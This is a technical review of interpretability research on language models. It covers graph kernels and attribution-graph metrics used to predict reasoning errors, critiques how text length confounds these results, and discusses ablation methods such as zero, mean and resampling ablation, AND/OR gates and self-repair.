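Graph kernels measure similarity by turning each graph into a list of features and comparing the lists. Depending on the features, they can detect similar wiring even when two graphs share few edges. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, compared several types:

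- *Edge slots* have one entry for every possible edge, which records its weight, its sign or just its presence. This is close to comparing edges directly.
- *Weisfeiler–Lehman features* describe neighbourhoods. Each node starts with a label and then repeatedly gets a new one based on its own label and those of its neighbours. The features count how often each label occurs.
- *Graphlet features* count patterns of three nodes, as a triad census does.
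- *Spectral features* summarise the overall shape of the graph, using eigenvalues of a matrix derived from it.

Each node in their graphs was a position in GPT-2 small's residual stream, at one layer and one token. The researchers ran the model on corrupted versions of prompts like the one about Mary and John, restored one node at a time to its original value and measured the change in the correct token's logit. They joined two nodes if these effects rose and fell together across prompts, and kept each node's five strongest outgoing edges. An edge therefore represents a correlation between two measured causal effects, and doesn't show that one node affects the other.

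They had also planned to weight each edge more directly, by the effect of restoring nodes u and v together minus the effect of restoring u alone. They interpret a large weight as a sign that u acts through v, but the formula doesn't support this. If u adds 1 to the logit, v independently adds 2 and both together add 3, the weight is 2 even though neither acts through the other. If v passed on all of u's effect and nothing else, the weight would be 0. Testing every pair also requires a lot of compute, so they tried paired restoration only on selected edges. Restoring u changed v's activation more for strongly correlated pairs (average score 0.373) than for random pairs (0.122).

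The main test was whether a classifier could tell which of two kinds of corruption had produced a graph. The researchers made many graphs for each kind by resampling 100 prompts, using separate prompts for training and testing. In the original pair of corruptions, the number of times each name appeared gave away the answer, so they added a second pair with matched counts. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50:

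| Information given to the classifier | Original pair | Matched pair |
|---|---|---|
| Simple features of the prompt text | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Patching effects without a graph | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Edge slots with signs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weisfeiler–Lehman features | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Graphlet features | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Spectral features | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Edge slots after shuffling the edges | 0.51 | 0.50 |

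In the original pair, knowing which nodes an edge connects was much more useful than knowing the graph's overall shape. The difference shrank with more data. Spectral features reached 0.91 with 500 prompts per corruption instead of 100, though the researchers ran this test only once. In the matched pair, even the simplest graph features gave perfect results, so the test was too easy to show which features were better. The paper's plots of the matched prompts' effects cover 11 and 10 token positions, so these prompts may also have differed in length.

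A harder test used four sets of prompts from two kinds of task, so chance accuracy was 0.25. The classifier reached an accuracy of 0.75 with signed edge slots, 0.71 with Weisfeiler–Lehman features and 0.76 with the patching effects without a graph. When the sets came from three kinds of task, it reached 0.76 with the prompt text alone, as high as with any graph features. Each set contributed many resampled graphs, so these results show how well the classifier recognises a few known sets, not how well it would compare new circuits.

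Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri present the graphs as a compressed form of the patching data whose edges researchers can inspect. Inspectable edges are a plausible benefit, but the compression is doubtful here. The patching data had 120 numbers per sample, one for each node, while the edge-slot version had 14,280 and a shortened version still had 1,024. The graph features that were smaller than the patching data, including the graphlet and spectral ones, scored at most 0.76 on the original pair, compared with 1.00 for the patching data.

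## Predicting model errors from graph metrics

If right and wrong answers produce graphs of different shapes, a program could flag likely mistakes without knowing the correct answer. Researchers have tested this by computing graph metrics for thousands of model outputs and training a classifier to separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. These classifiers predict errors better than chance, and often better than the model's own confidence does. It is less clear whether the graph's shape explains this, because longer texts produce larger graphs and may also be more likely to contain an error.

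### Classifying steps of reasoning

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. The researchers, from Meta and the University of Edinburgh, used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a procedure with four stages:

1. Train a per-layer transcoder for each MLP layer and put it in the layer's place. Each transcoder has 131,072 features and keeps only the 128 most active ones at each token.
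2. Build an attribution graph at the last token of every reasoning step, with at most 4,096 feature nodes, and prune it to the nodes and edges that carry about 80% of the influence.
3. Turn the graph into a fixed list of numbers.
4. Train a classifier on these lists to predict whether a step is correct. The main results use gradient boosting, which adds up the votes of many small decision trees.

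The graph describes how the model predicts the token that follows the step, so it does not directly show how the model arrived at the 22 in "15 + 7 = 22". Features from that calculation may still appear in the graph.

The numbers fall into three families:

| Family | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Global statistics | Number of active features, feature nodes and error nodes left after pruning, probability of the most likely next token, entropy of the output |
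| Node statistics | Average influence, influence of the error nodes, average, maximum and spread of feature activations, number of active features in each layer |
| Topological statistics | Number and weights of edges, density, degree, betweenness, number of components, shortest paths |

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. Entropy and the probability of the top token are ordinary measures of confidence that come from the model's output and don't require a graph. The families also split up the measures of graph size, with node counts under global statistics and edge counts under topology.

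### Rare errors and the main results

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on logical expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems in words. Incorrect steps were rare in all three:

| Data | Steps | Incorrect | Approximate number incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 126,624 | 0.2% | 250 |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 1,900 |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 580 |

A larger Llama model labeled every step as correct or incorrect. For logic and arithmetic, the researchers kept a label only if it matched the result of a program that evaluated the expressions. On a sample of about 700 of these steps, human annotators agreed with the model 84.1% of the time and with one another 87.3% of the time. Most disagreements were about steps that followed a mistake, so the researchers discarded everything after the first incorrect step.

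They measured performance mainly by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 50 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph classifier | 75.87 | 92.47 | 70.17 |
| Best baseline | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |

The arithmetic result is impressive, but AUROC does not account for how rare errors are. To catch 95% of the incorrect arithmetic steps, the classifier must also flag 37.09% of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps with 120 errors, it would catch about 114 errors and wrongly flag roughly 3,700 correct steps, so only 3% of the flagged steps would be incorrect. The logic result is imprecise because the test set, a fifth of the data, contains only about 50 incorrect steps.

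The gap is hard to interpret because the strongest baselines were confidence scores that need no training, while the graph classifier learned from labelled examples of the same task. The researchers also trained two classifiers on the model's hidden states, but these scored between 52 and 57 on every data set. For logic and GSM8K, they worked best on the token embeddings, which the model has not yet processed. A classifier trained on a few simple numbers, such as the length of the text and the model's confidence, would have been a tougher baseline.

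### Which features carry the signal

Zhao and colleagues removed one family of features at a time and retrained the arithmetic classifier:

| Features | AUROC | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three families | 92.47 | 37.09% |
| Without global statistics | 89.62 | 44.54% |
| Without node statistics | 88.31 | 49.07% |
| Without topological statistics | 90.89 | 39.19% |

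Removing topology lowered AUROC the least, by 1.6 points. The score fell by nearly as much, 1.1 points, when the researchers gave the transcoders extra training on chat data. Topology could still contain useful information, because the feature families overlap. Density, for example, depends on the number of nodes, which the global statistics also include. The researchers didn't report a classifier with only the topological features, which would settle how much topology can predict by itself.

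The 2.9-point drop from removing the global statistics is also ambiguous. These statistics include both the node counts and the model's confidence, and the experiment did not remove the two separately.

The total number of active features, one of the global statistics, may be a proxy for text length. It was among the classifier inputs that differed most clearly between correct and incorrect GSM8K steps. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each transcoder keeps 128 features per token, so each token adds at most 32 × 128 = 4,096 active features. If the researchers counted active features before limiting and pruning the graph, a text of 50 tokens would have about 205,000 and a text of 100 tokens about 410,000. The classifier would then have received an almost exact token count. A count made after pruning would depend less directly on length.

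### Errors visible before the step

The researchers also built graphs at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step they wanted to judge:

| Position of the graph | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the previous step | 68.66 | 85.95 | 70.32 |
| End of the step itself | 75.87 | 92.47 | 70.17 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the later position is better because the graph then contains evidence of the failed computation. The later position was better in five of their nine comparisons, which used AUROC and two other measures. But on arithmetic, the earlier graph's AUROC was already 36 points above chance, compared with 42 for the later graph, and on GSM8K the later graph did not improve the AUROC. A graph built before the step cannot contain a trace of the mistake in it. It may instead contain signs that the next step is hard, that the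 model is uncertain or that the text has become long.

Difficulty is related to errors in these data, but it can't explain most of the arithmetic result. The model's final answer was right for 94.83% of arithmetic expressions with three operators but only 52.8% of those with ten, and expressions with more operators are longer. If each operator takes one step and incorrect steps are spread across difficulty levels as wrong final answers are, a classifier using only the number of operators would have an AUROC of roughly 60. The graph classifier also kept its lead over the baselines when the researchers tested expressions with five, seven and ten operators separately.

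Those tests did not control for how far the model had got through its solution. This could matter on GSM8K, because the judge's instructions were to label introductory phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step" as correct. These phrases usually come first, when the text is still short. A classifier can gain some accuracy by telling them apart from calculations, without detecting any reasoning errors.

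### Transfer between tasks

If the graphs showed some general sign of faulty reasoning, a classifier trained on one task should also work on others. Zhao and colleagues found that it mostly does not:

| Training data | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
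| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |
| Best baseline | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |

The arithmetic classifier scored only 57.04 on GSM8K, lower than a confidence score that needs no training. Two results were below 50, so the classifier tended to rank correct steps as more suspicious than incorrect ones. A classifier beat the best baseline on a new task only once, when it was trained on arithmetic and tested on logic.

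The researchers conclude that different kinds of reasoning fail in structurally different ways. The classifier would also transfer poorly if it relied on size or length, since a graph that is large for a short logical expression may be small for a word problem. Training on all three tasks restores most of the performance, which fits both explanations because the classifier could recognise the task from the graph and apply a separate rule to each.

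*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly the same features to code written by Gemma 2 2B, with one graph for each line and labels from GPT-4o. The classifier had an AUROC of 79.89 for Python, 68.06 for Java and 72.21 for C++, while the best baselines scored between 51 and 59. When it was trained on one language and tested on another, its scores fell to between 53 and 62. The margin over the strongest baseline for each language was then small, and the classifier trained on Python scored 57.10 on C++, below a baseline with 59.07. The researchers describe these results as robust generalisation because every score was higher than that of the baseline based on the top token's probability.

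Length may also affect the code results. On Python, AUROC rose from about 80 to nearly 92 as the programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. He et al. attribute this to the richer internal activity in longer sequences, but longer programs also vary more in text length, which would help a classifier that relied on length. The total number of active features again differed between correct and incorrect lines, and the paper's main comparisons do not include a classifier based on size or length alone.

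### Six metrics for retrieval-based answers

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a model documents to consult before it answers a question. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* examines why models still make mistakes when the documents contain the answer. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several passages. It wrote out its reasoning, and another language model judged the answers. For each question set, the researchers compared graphs from 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers, so half the answers were wrong, a far higher share than in the data Zhao and colleagues used.

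They first traced attributions between features, then added these up for each pair of token positions. The nodes of the resulting graphs are therefore tokens in the question, documents and answer. (The paper's formal definition instead has a separate node for each token at each layer.) The team calculated six metrics:

| Metric | Definition | In graphs of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Longest path | Most edges on any directed route | Longer |
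| Average degree | Incoming and outgoing edges per node | Higher |
| Density | Edges divided by ordered pairs of nodes | Higher |
| Disconnected triads | Share of three-node sets with no edges | Lower |
| Branching triads | Share of three-node sets in which two nodes point to the third | Higher |
| Maximum PageRank | Highest PageRank of any node | Lower |

The pattern was the same in all three sets, and Qwen3 8B gave similar results. The researchers conclude that correct answers come from deeper reasoning with better connected, more evenly distributed evidence, while incorrect answers come from shallow, fragmented processing.

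The paper contradicts itself about branching triads. It defines them as two nodes feeding one, and first describes this as information from several sources merging. When it discusses the results, it takes a high share of these triads as a sign that nodes distribute information to several others, but that would be a different triad, with one node feeding two. If the calculation follows the definition, the result is evidence of merging.

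### What follows from size and density

The retrieved documents had a fixed size, but the model's written reasoning could be any length. The paper reports no control for the length of the answer or the question. Because the nodes are token positions, a longer answer can add nodes to the graph.

Two of the six findings could result from larger graphs. A path through token positions can have at most one edge fewer than there are tokens, so longer texts allow longer paths even when the reasoning is no deeper. If each layer had separate nodes, the number of layers would limit path length instead. PageRank scores sum to 1, so the average score falls from 0.005 in a graph of 200 nodes to 0.0025 in a graph of 400. The highest score will usually fall too, which makes the evidence look more evenly distributed.

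The density result doesn't fit this explanation, because larger graphs are usually less dense and the graphs of correct answers were denser. Smaller graphs could explain the higher density, but we would then expect shorter paths and a higher maximum PageRank. Graph size alone therefore doesn't easily explain the whole pattern.

A difference in density between graphs of the same size could explain more of it. Suppose two graphs each have 101 nodes in a fixed order, with edges placed at random from earlier nodes to later ones:

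| | Sparser graph | Denser graph |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an edge between any two nodes | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Density over ordered pairs | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average degree | 20 | 40 |
| Disconnected triads | 51% | 22% |
| Two nodes pointing to a third, with no other edge | 3% | 10% |

The longest path is also usually longer in a denser graph. Five of the six findings may therefore be the same finding, that correct answers have denser graphs, and the sixth may be related to it. Comparing the triads with those of random graphs with the same number of edges would show whether density leaves anything unexplained.

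Some of the metrics also reveal graph size when combined. With average degree and density defined as in the paper, the number of nodes is

N = 1 + average degree / (2 × density).

A classifier that receives average degree and density has enough information to work out the graph's size, even without a node count. For example, a directed graph with a density of 0.1 and an average degree of 20, counting both incoming and outgoing edges, has 1 + 20/(2 × 0.1) = 101 nodes.

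### Detecting wrong answers from these graphs

The researchers next trained a graph neural network, which learns directly from nodes and edges, to predict whether an answer was correct. The network received the type, degree and PageRank of each node, the weight of each edge and the overall metrics. For each set of questions, the researchers used 500 graphs for training and validation and another 500 for testing, half of them from incorrect answers.

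Accuracy was 11.53% higher on average than with self-judging, in which the same model classifies its own answer as right or wrong. The paper doesn't make clear whether this is a difference in percentage points or a relative change. Elsewhere it reports a rise from 56.5% to 61.6% as a 9% improvement, which is the relative change.

Self-judging is also at a disadvantage in this comparison. The test treats the model as having judged an answer correct whenever it assigns a higher probability to "Yes" than to "No". If the model assigns too high a probability to "Yes" in general, its accuracy on a balanced test will be close to 50%, even if it is reliably less confident about its wrong answers. The graph network, by contrast, learned its cut-off from balanced examples. Comparing the two by AUROC would remove this advantage, because AUROC does not depend on a cut-off.

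The network can also measure length in several ways. One of its steps sums a value over all the nodes, so the total can grow with the size of the graph. Each node is also labeled with its type, so the network could in principle count the answer tokens. The paper reports no tests of the network without particular features or on a set of questions it was not trained on, so it is hard to know what the predictions rely on.

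### What the interventions changed

Both teams also tried to correct errors by intervening in the model, and both had some success. Neither intervention acted on a graph metric.

In one example from Zhao et al., the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After adding 5 and 9, it multiplied 7 by 14 instead of first adding the remaining 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers found a highly active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set the feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7 and reached the correct answer, 147. In a second example, they corrected a sign error by strengthening a multiplication feature. He et al. also fixed a bug in a search function by switching off one feature.

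These cases suggest that particular features contributed to particular mistakes, but they don't show that low density or high betweenness caused any of them. The researchers chose the features by their meaning and activation, and could have found the same multiplication feature without calculating any graph metrics.

The intervention for retrieval-based answers came from a separate analysis of 667 questions whose documents mixed useful and irrelevant passages. In correct answers, more of the attribution ran between question tokens, and less ran from the question to parts of the answer that matched the documents. These totals sum the attribution over all token pairs in each group, so they also depend on the lengths of the question and answer.

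The researchers then changed the attention weights. In the early layers, they multiplied attention among question tokens by 1.5 and halved attention to the documents. In later layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the generated text by 1.5. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 correct answers.

The gain was small, and the evaluation used the same 667 questions that had suggested the changes. The paper doesn't compare these changes with other ways of rescaling attention by similar amounts, or report whether the new graphs had longer paths, higher density or a lower maximum PageRank. The result supports the idea that attention to the question matters, but it doesn't show whether the six metrics have anything to do with the improvement.

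### Length as a rival explanation

Length is a serious alternative predictor because it predicts errors surprisingly well in other work on language models. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of methods for detecting hallucinations (false or unsupported statements), found that hallucinated responses tended to be longer and that simple length measures often matched or outperformed more sophisticated detectors. *HalluCXR* (2026) found the same for models that interpret chest X-rays. A classifier using only response length had an AUROC of 84.3, and adding the model's confidence and information about the question raised it only to 85.8.

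Some structural measures are also closely tied to text length by definition. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared transcoder graphs for 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers about images. One measure is the number of token positions between the start and end of a pathway. It can't exceed the length of the text, so a difference between the two groups is hard to interpret without knowing how long their texts were.

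However, internal signals can predict errors among outputs of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divided outputs into four groups by length and compared an external judge with a detector that used the model's internal states, though not graph metrics. The internal detector had a higher AUROC in every group, at 95.5 to 98.0 against 89.4 to 96.8 for the judge.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a useful procedure, which compares each detector with a plain token count on the same responses, then repeats the test within five groups of similar length. It does not work for every data set. In one, 99.45% of the responses stopped at the 256-token limit, so their lengths barely varied. Lengths also vary somewhat within each group.

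### The closest test so far

In *Interpreting Supervised Pairwise Graph Representations*, Brekin, Moldavskaya and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether graph structure predicts errors better than length and confidence. They trained a very small transformer, with about 236,000 parameters, to reverse sequences, and stopped training when it got 72.4% right. They then tried to predict its errors on 2,000 test sequences.

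Their graphs differ from attribution graphs. Each node is one of the 64 coordinates of the model's average hidden state. For every pair of coordinates, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict from their two values whether the output was correct. The edge weight is high when the classifier is confident that the output was correct or confident that it was wrong. The edges therefore already contain information about errors before anyone measures the graph's shape.

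| Information given to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Sequence length | 62.8 |
| Model's confidence | 79.9 |
| Confidence and length | 84.0 |
| Graph and confidence | 83.9 |
| Graph without confidence | 68.7 |
| Hidden states without a graph | 68.6 |

Adding the graph to the model's confidence seemed to improve error prediction by 4 points, but adding sequence length improved it just as much. Brekin and colleagues could recover sequence length almost perfectly from the hidden state used to build the graph. When they compared only sequences of exactly the same length, the graph classifier scored 80.6 and confidence alone scored 81.7, a small but statistically reliable difference.

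This closely parallels the features Zhao and colleagues used, which combine the model's confidence with counts that may reflect length. In Brekin and colleagues' experiment, confidence and length were each fairly weak predictors alone, or at least weaker than the two together. So a modest score from a baseline that uses only confidence doesn't rule out a strong score from one that uses both.

The study also shows why a statistically significant difference in a graph metric is weak evidence. Average betweenness differed between correct and incorrect outputs with a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻²¹, but a classifier given every node's betweenness had an AUROC of 62.9, practically the same as length alone. In another analysis, node centrality and the specialisation of attention heads had correlations as strong as 0.935. These correlations arose because both quantities changed with length, and they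 disappeared among sequences of equal length.

In a second experiment, the researchers used published graphs of brain scans, in which each edge records how strongly a pair of regions suggests one of two mental states. Adding centrality and other topological measures to each region's average edge weight changed AUROC by at most 0.4 points. Like the first experiment, this suggests that simple local information can account for most of a graph's predictive power.

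These results can't be applied directly to Llama because the transformer was tiny, the task was artificial and the graphs did not trace how one feature affects another. The experiment shows that length can produce a graph classifier's apparent advantage, but not that it did so in the larger studies.

### The missing comparison

No study of attribution graphs appears to have published the most obvious control, a classifier that receives only the number of nodes, the number of edges and the length of the text. It would cost little to run, because anyone who has already calculated the full set of features has these numbers too. A useful version would add information in stages and use the same kind of classifier each time:

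| Information given to the classifier | What an improvement over the previous row would mean |
|---|---|
| Text length and position of the step | (Starting point) |
| Also node count and edge count | Graph size says more than text length |
| Also output probability and entropy | The model's confidence adds information |
| Also activations and influence | Strongly active or influential features matter |
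| Also paths, centrality and triads | The wiring itself matters |

Text length should be measured separately for the question, the earlier steps and the current step in chain-of-thought reasoning, and for the question, documents and answer in retrieval. The steps from one problem should all be in the training data or all in the test data, since the classifier could otherwise learn to recognise particular problems.

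The order of the rows matters because the features overlap. If topology came first, we would attribute to it any information about length that it contains. Repeating the final comparison among texts of nearly equal length would provide a second check, because a metric that predicts errors only through length should lose most of its predictive value there. Testing each classifier on a new task would provide another check.

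A stricter control would be to randomise the graphs with edge swaps that respect layers and token positions, then recalculate the topological metrics and retrain the classifier. If the classifier predicts errors equally well from the randomised graphs, the particular connections between features add nothing to the prediction beyond degrees, layers and token positions.

The arithmetic result of 92.47 is high enough that length and size may well not explain all of it. They could more easily explain the GSM8K result of 70.17, because a graph built before the step predicts errors just as well. If a simple baseline matched the graph classifier on both tasks, the classifier could still detect errors, but there would be little reason to use it. Building an attribution graph for every step takes orders of magnitude more computation than reading the model's confidence and counting tokens.

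## Testing a structural reading by intervention

A structural reading turns a number into a claim about the model, such as "this hub is a bottleneck" or "this module does syntax". The error-prediction studies intervened on features or attention weights rather than on a part that a metric had singled out, so they did not test such claims. To test one, researchers damage the part in question and check whether the model fails in the predicted way.

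### An ablation test with matched controls

For a claimed hub, the test has five steps:

1. Write down the predicted effect before running anything. If a feature is a bottleneck for the answer "Austin", removing it should cost nearly all of that answer's lead over the alternatives and leave unrelated prompts alone.
2. Ablate the named node, or only the edges that the claim is about.
3. Ablate control nodes from the same layer, with similar activation sizes and similar degrees.
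4. Run both on prompts that played no part in finding the hub. Many of Drori's pronoun circuits failed as soon as both names had the same gender, which the original prompts could not have revealed.
5. Report where the hub's effect falls among the effects of the controls, along with a measure of general damage, such as the model's loss on ordinary text.

Testing a claim about a module also requires comparing tasks. If a group of heads processes syntax, removing it should harm subject–verb agreement much more than, say, the recall of facts. If it harms both equally, the heads may be important but not specific to syntax.

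Each kind of matching rules out a simpler explanation. Matching by layer matters because more components can receive an early node's output. *Learning Connectivity of Neural Networks from a Topological Perspective* (2020) describes removing single nodes from a network with every forward connection. Most removals made little difference, but the earlier nodes contributed more. Matching by activation size matters because deleting a large output is a larger change than deleting a small one.

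Whether the controls should have the same degree as the node being tested depends on the claim. They should if the claim is that the node matters because of its position, but not if the claim is that it matters because it has many edges, since matching would remove the difference being tested. *Stochastic Dynamics of Large-Scale Motif-Embedded Spiking Neuronal Networks* (2026) has a good design for the second case. It simulated biological neurons and compared removing the hubs with removing the same number of random neurons, and with removing the same number of random connections. The intact network and both controls responded to a stimulus in near-synchrony after about 25 milliseconds. Without its hubs, the network responded later, more weakly and less synchronously, so the number of neurons or connections removed can't explain the damage.

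In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) ran a matched test on GPT-2 small. Wang built a weight graph of the model's 144 attention heads by measuring how closely the directions each head writes to line up with the directions later heads read from. One of the graph's five communities had 30 heads, including all five known induction heads. Induction heads let a model copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, so removing this community should destroy copying.

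To measure copying, Wang gave the model a block of 128 random tokens twice and recorded how much better it predicted the second copy. Fixing the 30 heads' outputs at their averages removed 94.7% of this gain. Doing the same to five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%. These sets were not matched to the 30 heads on activation size or degree, and with only five, the smallest p-value possible from ranking is 1/6. The gap is too large for the small number of controls to matter here, but a subtler claim would need many more.

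Matching also becomes harder when the community is large. In some of the bigger models, it held more than half of the heads in a layer. If a community holds 12 of a layer's 20 heads, a layer-matched control must include at least four of those 12. Wang therefore also reports controls that match only the total number of heads.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

*Circuit Breaking* (2023) defines two ways to ablate a single edge. Zero ablation computes the target as if the source's output were zero, and mean ablation replaces that output with its average over the training data. A third method, resampling, replaces it with the source's output on another prompt. Ablating one edge instead of a whole node leaves the component's other roles intact, which helps when the component is polysemantic.

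Suppose a head outputs 6 when the right answer is "Mary" and 4 when it is "John". On a "Mary" prompt, the options have very different effects:

| Replacement | New value | Change | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| From another "Mary" prompt | 6 | 0 | +1 |
| Mean | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| From a "John" prompt | 4 | −2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −6 | −5 |

The last column uses a scale from Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. For a pair of prompts with opposite answers, let *m* be the midpoint of the component's two activations and Δ the activation on the partner prompt minus the activation on the current one. Replacing the activation with a value *v* gives a dose of

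λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

A dose of +1 leaves the signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. In the example, zero ablation pushes the activation five times as far from the midpoint as a full reversal would, to a value the head never normally produces.

Mean ablation is neutral only on average. If another pair of prompts has activations of 5.6 and 5.4, the same mean of 5 gives a dose of −5 for the prompt with 5.6, because the two activations differ by only 0.2. With resampling, the dose depends on which prompt supplies the replacement. In all three cases, the data determine the dose, so the researcher doesn't choose it.

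No ablation method consistently does the least damage. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018), an early study of image classifiers, found that whether zero or mean ablation worked better depended on the activation function, the regularisation during training and the order in which neurons were removed. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) compared methods on language models and vision transformers, and found that each could do the least damage in some setting, though resampling usually did the most. If ablating a hub does more damage than ablating its controls under only one method, the result is therefore weak evidence that the hub is a bottleneck.

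### When influence matches the damage

The example graph shows when a graph measure should predict the result of an ablation exactly. Suppose one unit of signal enters at each token and every other node adds up its weighted inputs. All six nodes then have a value of 1. Setting nodes to zero gives these results:

| Removed | Value of E | Value of O | Loss | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, "say a capital" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
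| D, "Texas" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| E, "say Austin" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C and D | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 |
| D and E | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 |

Influence matches the loss from removing any one node because the system is linear and influence adds up all the paths the signal takes. Adding the scores for D and E overstates the loss from removing both, because the path from D through E counts toward both scores.

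### The same wiring with AND and OR gates

Now keep every node and edge but change how O responds to its inputs. Suppose O outputs 1 if either C or D is active. Removing C costs nothing because D is enough, and removing D costs nothing because C is enough. If O instead needs both, removing either one costs everything:

| How O responds | Remove C | Remove D | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
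| Either is enough (OR) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Both are needed (AND) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All three rows have the same wiring diagram, so no measure calculated from it can distinguish them. Subtracting the two single losses from the joint loss does, giving 0, +1 and −1. This subtraction works only for nodes on separate paths. In the linear system, D and E score −0.3 just because one feeds the other.

Testing every pair takes a lot of computation, and it misses cases where three components back each other up. The 156 components of GPT-2 small form 620,620 groups of three. A structural measure can reduce the work by suggesting which groups to remove together, as Wang's community did. Removing only the five induction heads destroyed 60.8% of the copying gain, so the rest must have depended on other heads. Removing the community's other heads one at a time had almost no effect, but removing all 30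 together destroyed nearly the whole gain, which is the pattern redundancy produces.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as combinations of AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates, whose inputs contribute separately, as in the weighted sum. It shows that the direction of the intervention, noising or denoising, determines which gates a search can find. Noising starts from the normal run and corrupts one part at a time, while denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores one part at a time.

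| Gate | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Output fails | No effect |
| OR | No effect | Output returns |
| ADDER | Output falls | Output rises |

Running both searches therefore separates the gates. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates. The two searches need equivalent cut-offs, or some ADDER edges will be misclassified. Real components have graded effects, so the three types are best treated as extremes.

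Most circuit searches use noising. A search that removes edges one after another keeps part of an OR gate, because the last input becomes necessary once the others are gone. A search based on derivatives scores every edge on the intact model and can miss the gate completely. According to Chen and colleagues, the smallest faithful circuit needs all the inputs to AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. A model with five two-input OR gates would then have 32 equally small, equally faithful circuits. This is one way repeated searches could find circuits with little overlap. In their experiments on language models, OR gates typically connected backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often connected different functions that the task required.

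### Self-repair and standing counterweights

Some components seem to become more helpful after an ablation, an effect known as self-repair. In GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary and John task, "backup" heads contributed more when researchers ablated the heads that normally supply the name. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), by McGrath and colleagues, reported a similar effect between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. When they replaced a layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, later layers made up for some of the loss. Rushing and Nanda later attributed part of self-repair to normalisation and part to a few neurons in late layers, and concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

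Ahmad and colleagues, in a preprint from October 2026, argue that much of this apparent repair is the loss of an opposing effect that was already active. Suppose a neuron adds 4 to the correct answer's score and also drives a second neuron that subtracts 1. Removing the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 4. The model appears to have repaired a quarter of the damage even though no new component has become active.

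They tested this idea on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer. The researchers varied the dose to these core neurons and measured the contribution of 81 later units, mostly neurons and single directions in a head's output. Their model for each unit's contribution is a straight line,

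E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the core's signal and γ is the strength of the coupling. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, which makes the unit a counterweight, and in 16 it was positive. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. A true backup would stay flat until the signal had nearly gone and then rise.

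In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested on the Mary and John task followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the effect in the cases where it was checked.

The evidence comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer, and the researchers chose units that promote or suppress words related to truth. The response is linear only for doses between −1 and +1. Zero ablation can fall far outside that range, where the response levels off.

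If this account is right, the measured loss of 3 in the example is the neuron's net effect, and is misleading only as an estimate of its direct contribution. A signed sum over paths would also give 3, while an influence score based on absolute values would overstate the loss.

### Necessity, sufficiency and minimality

The same ideas apply to whole circuits. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) defines a circuit as necessary if removing it from the model removes the behaviour, sufficient if adding it to some minimal network produces the behaviour, and minimal if it contains only relevant parts. An input to an OR gate, for example, can be sufficient without being necessary.

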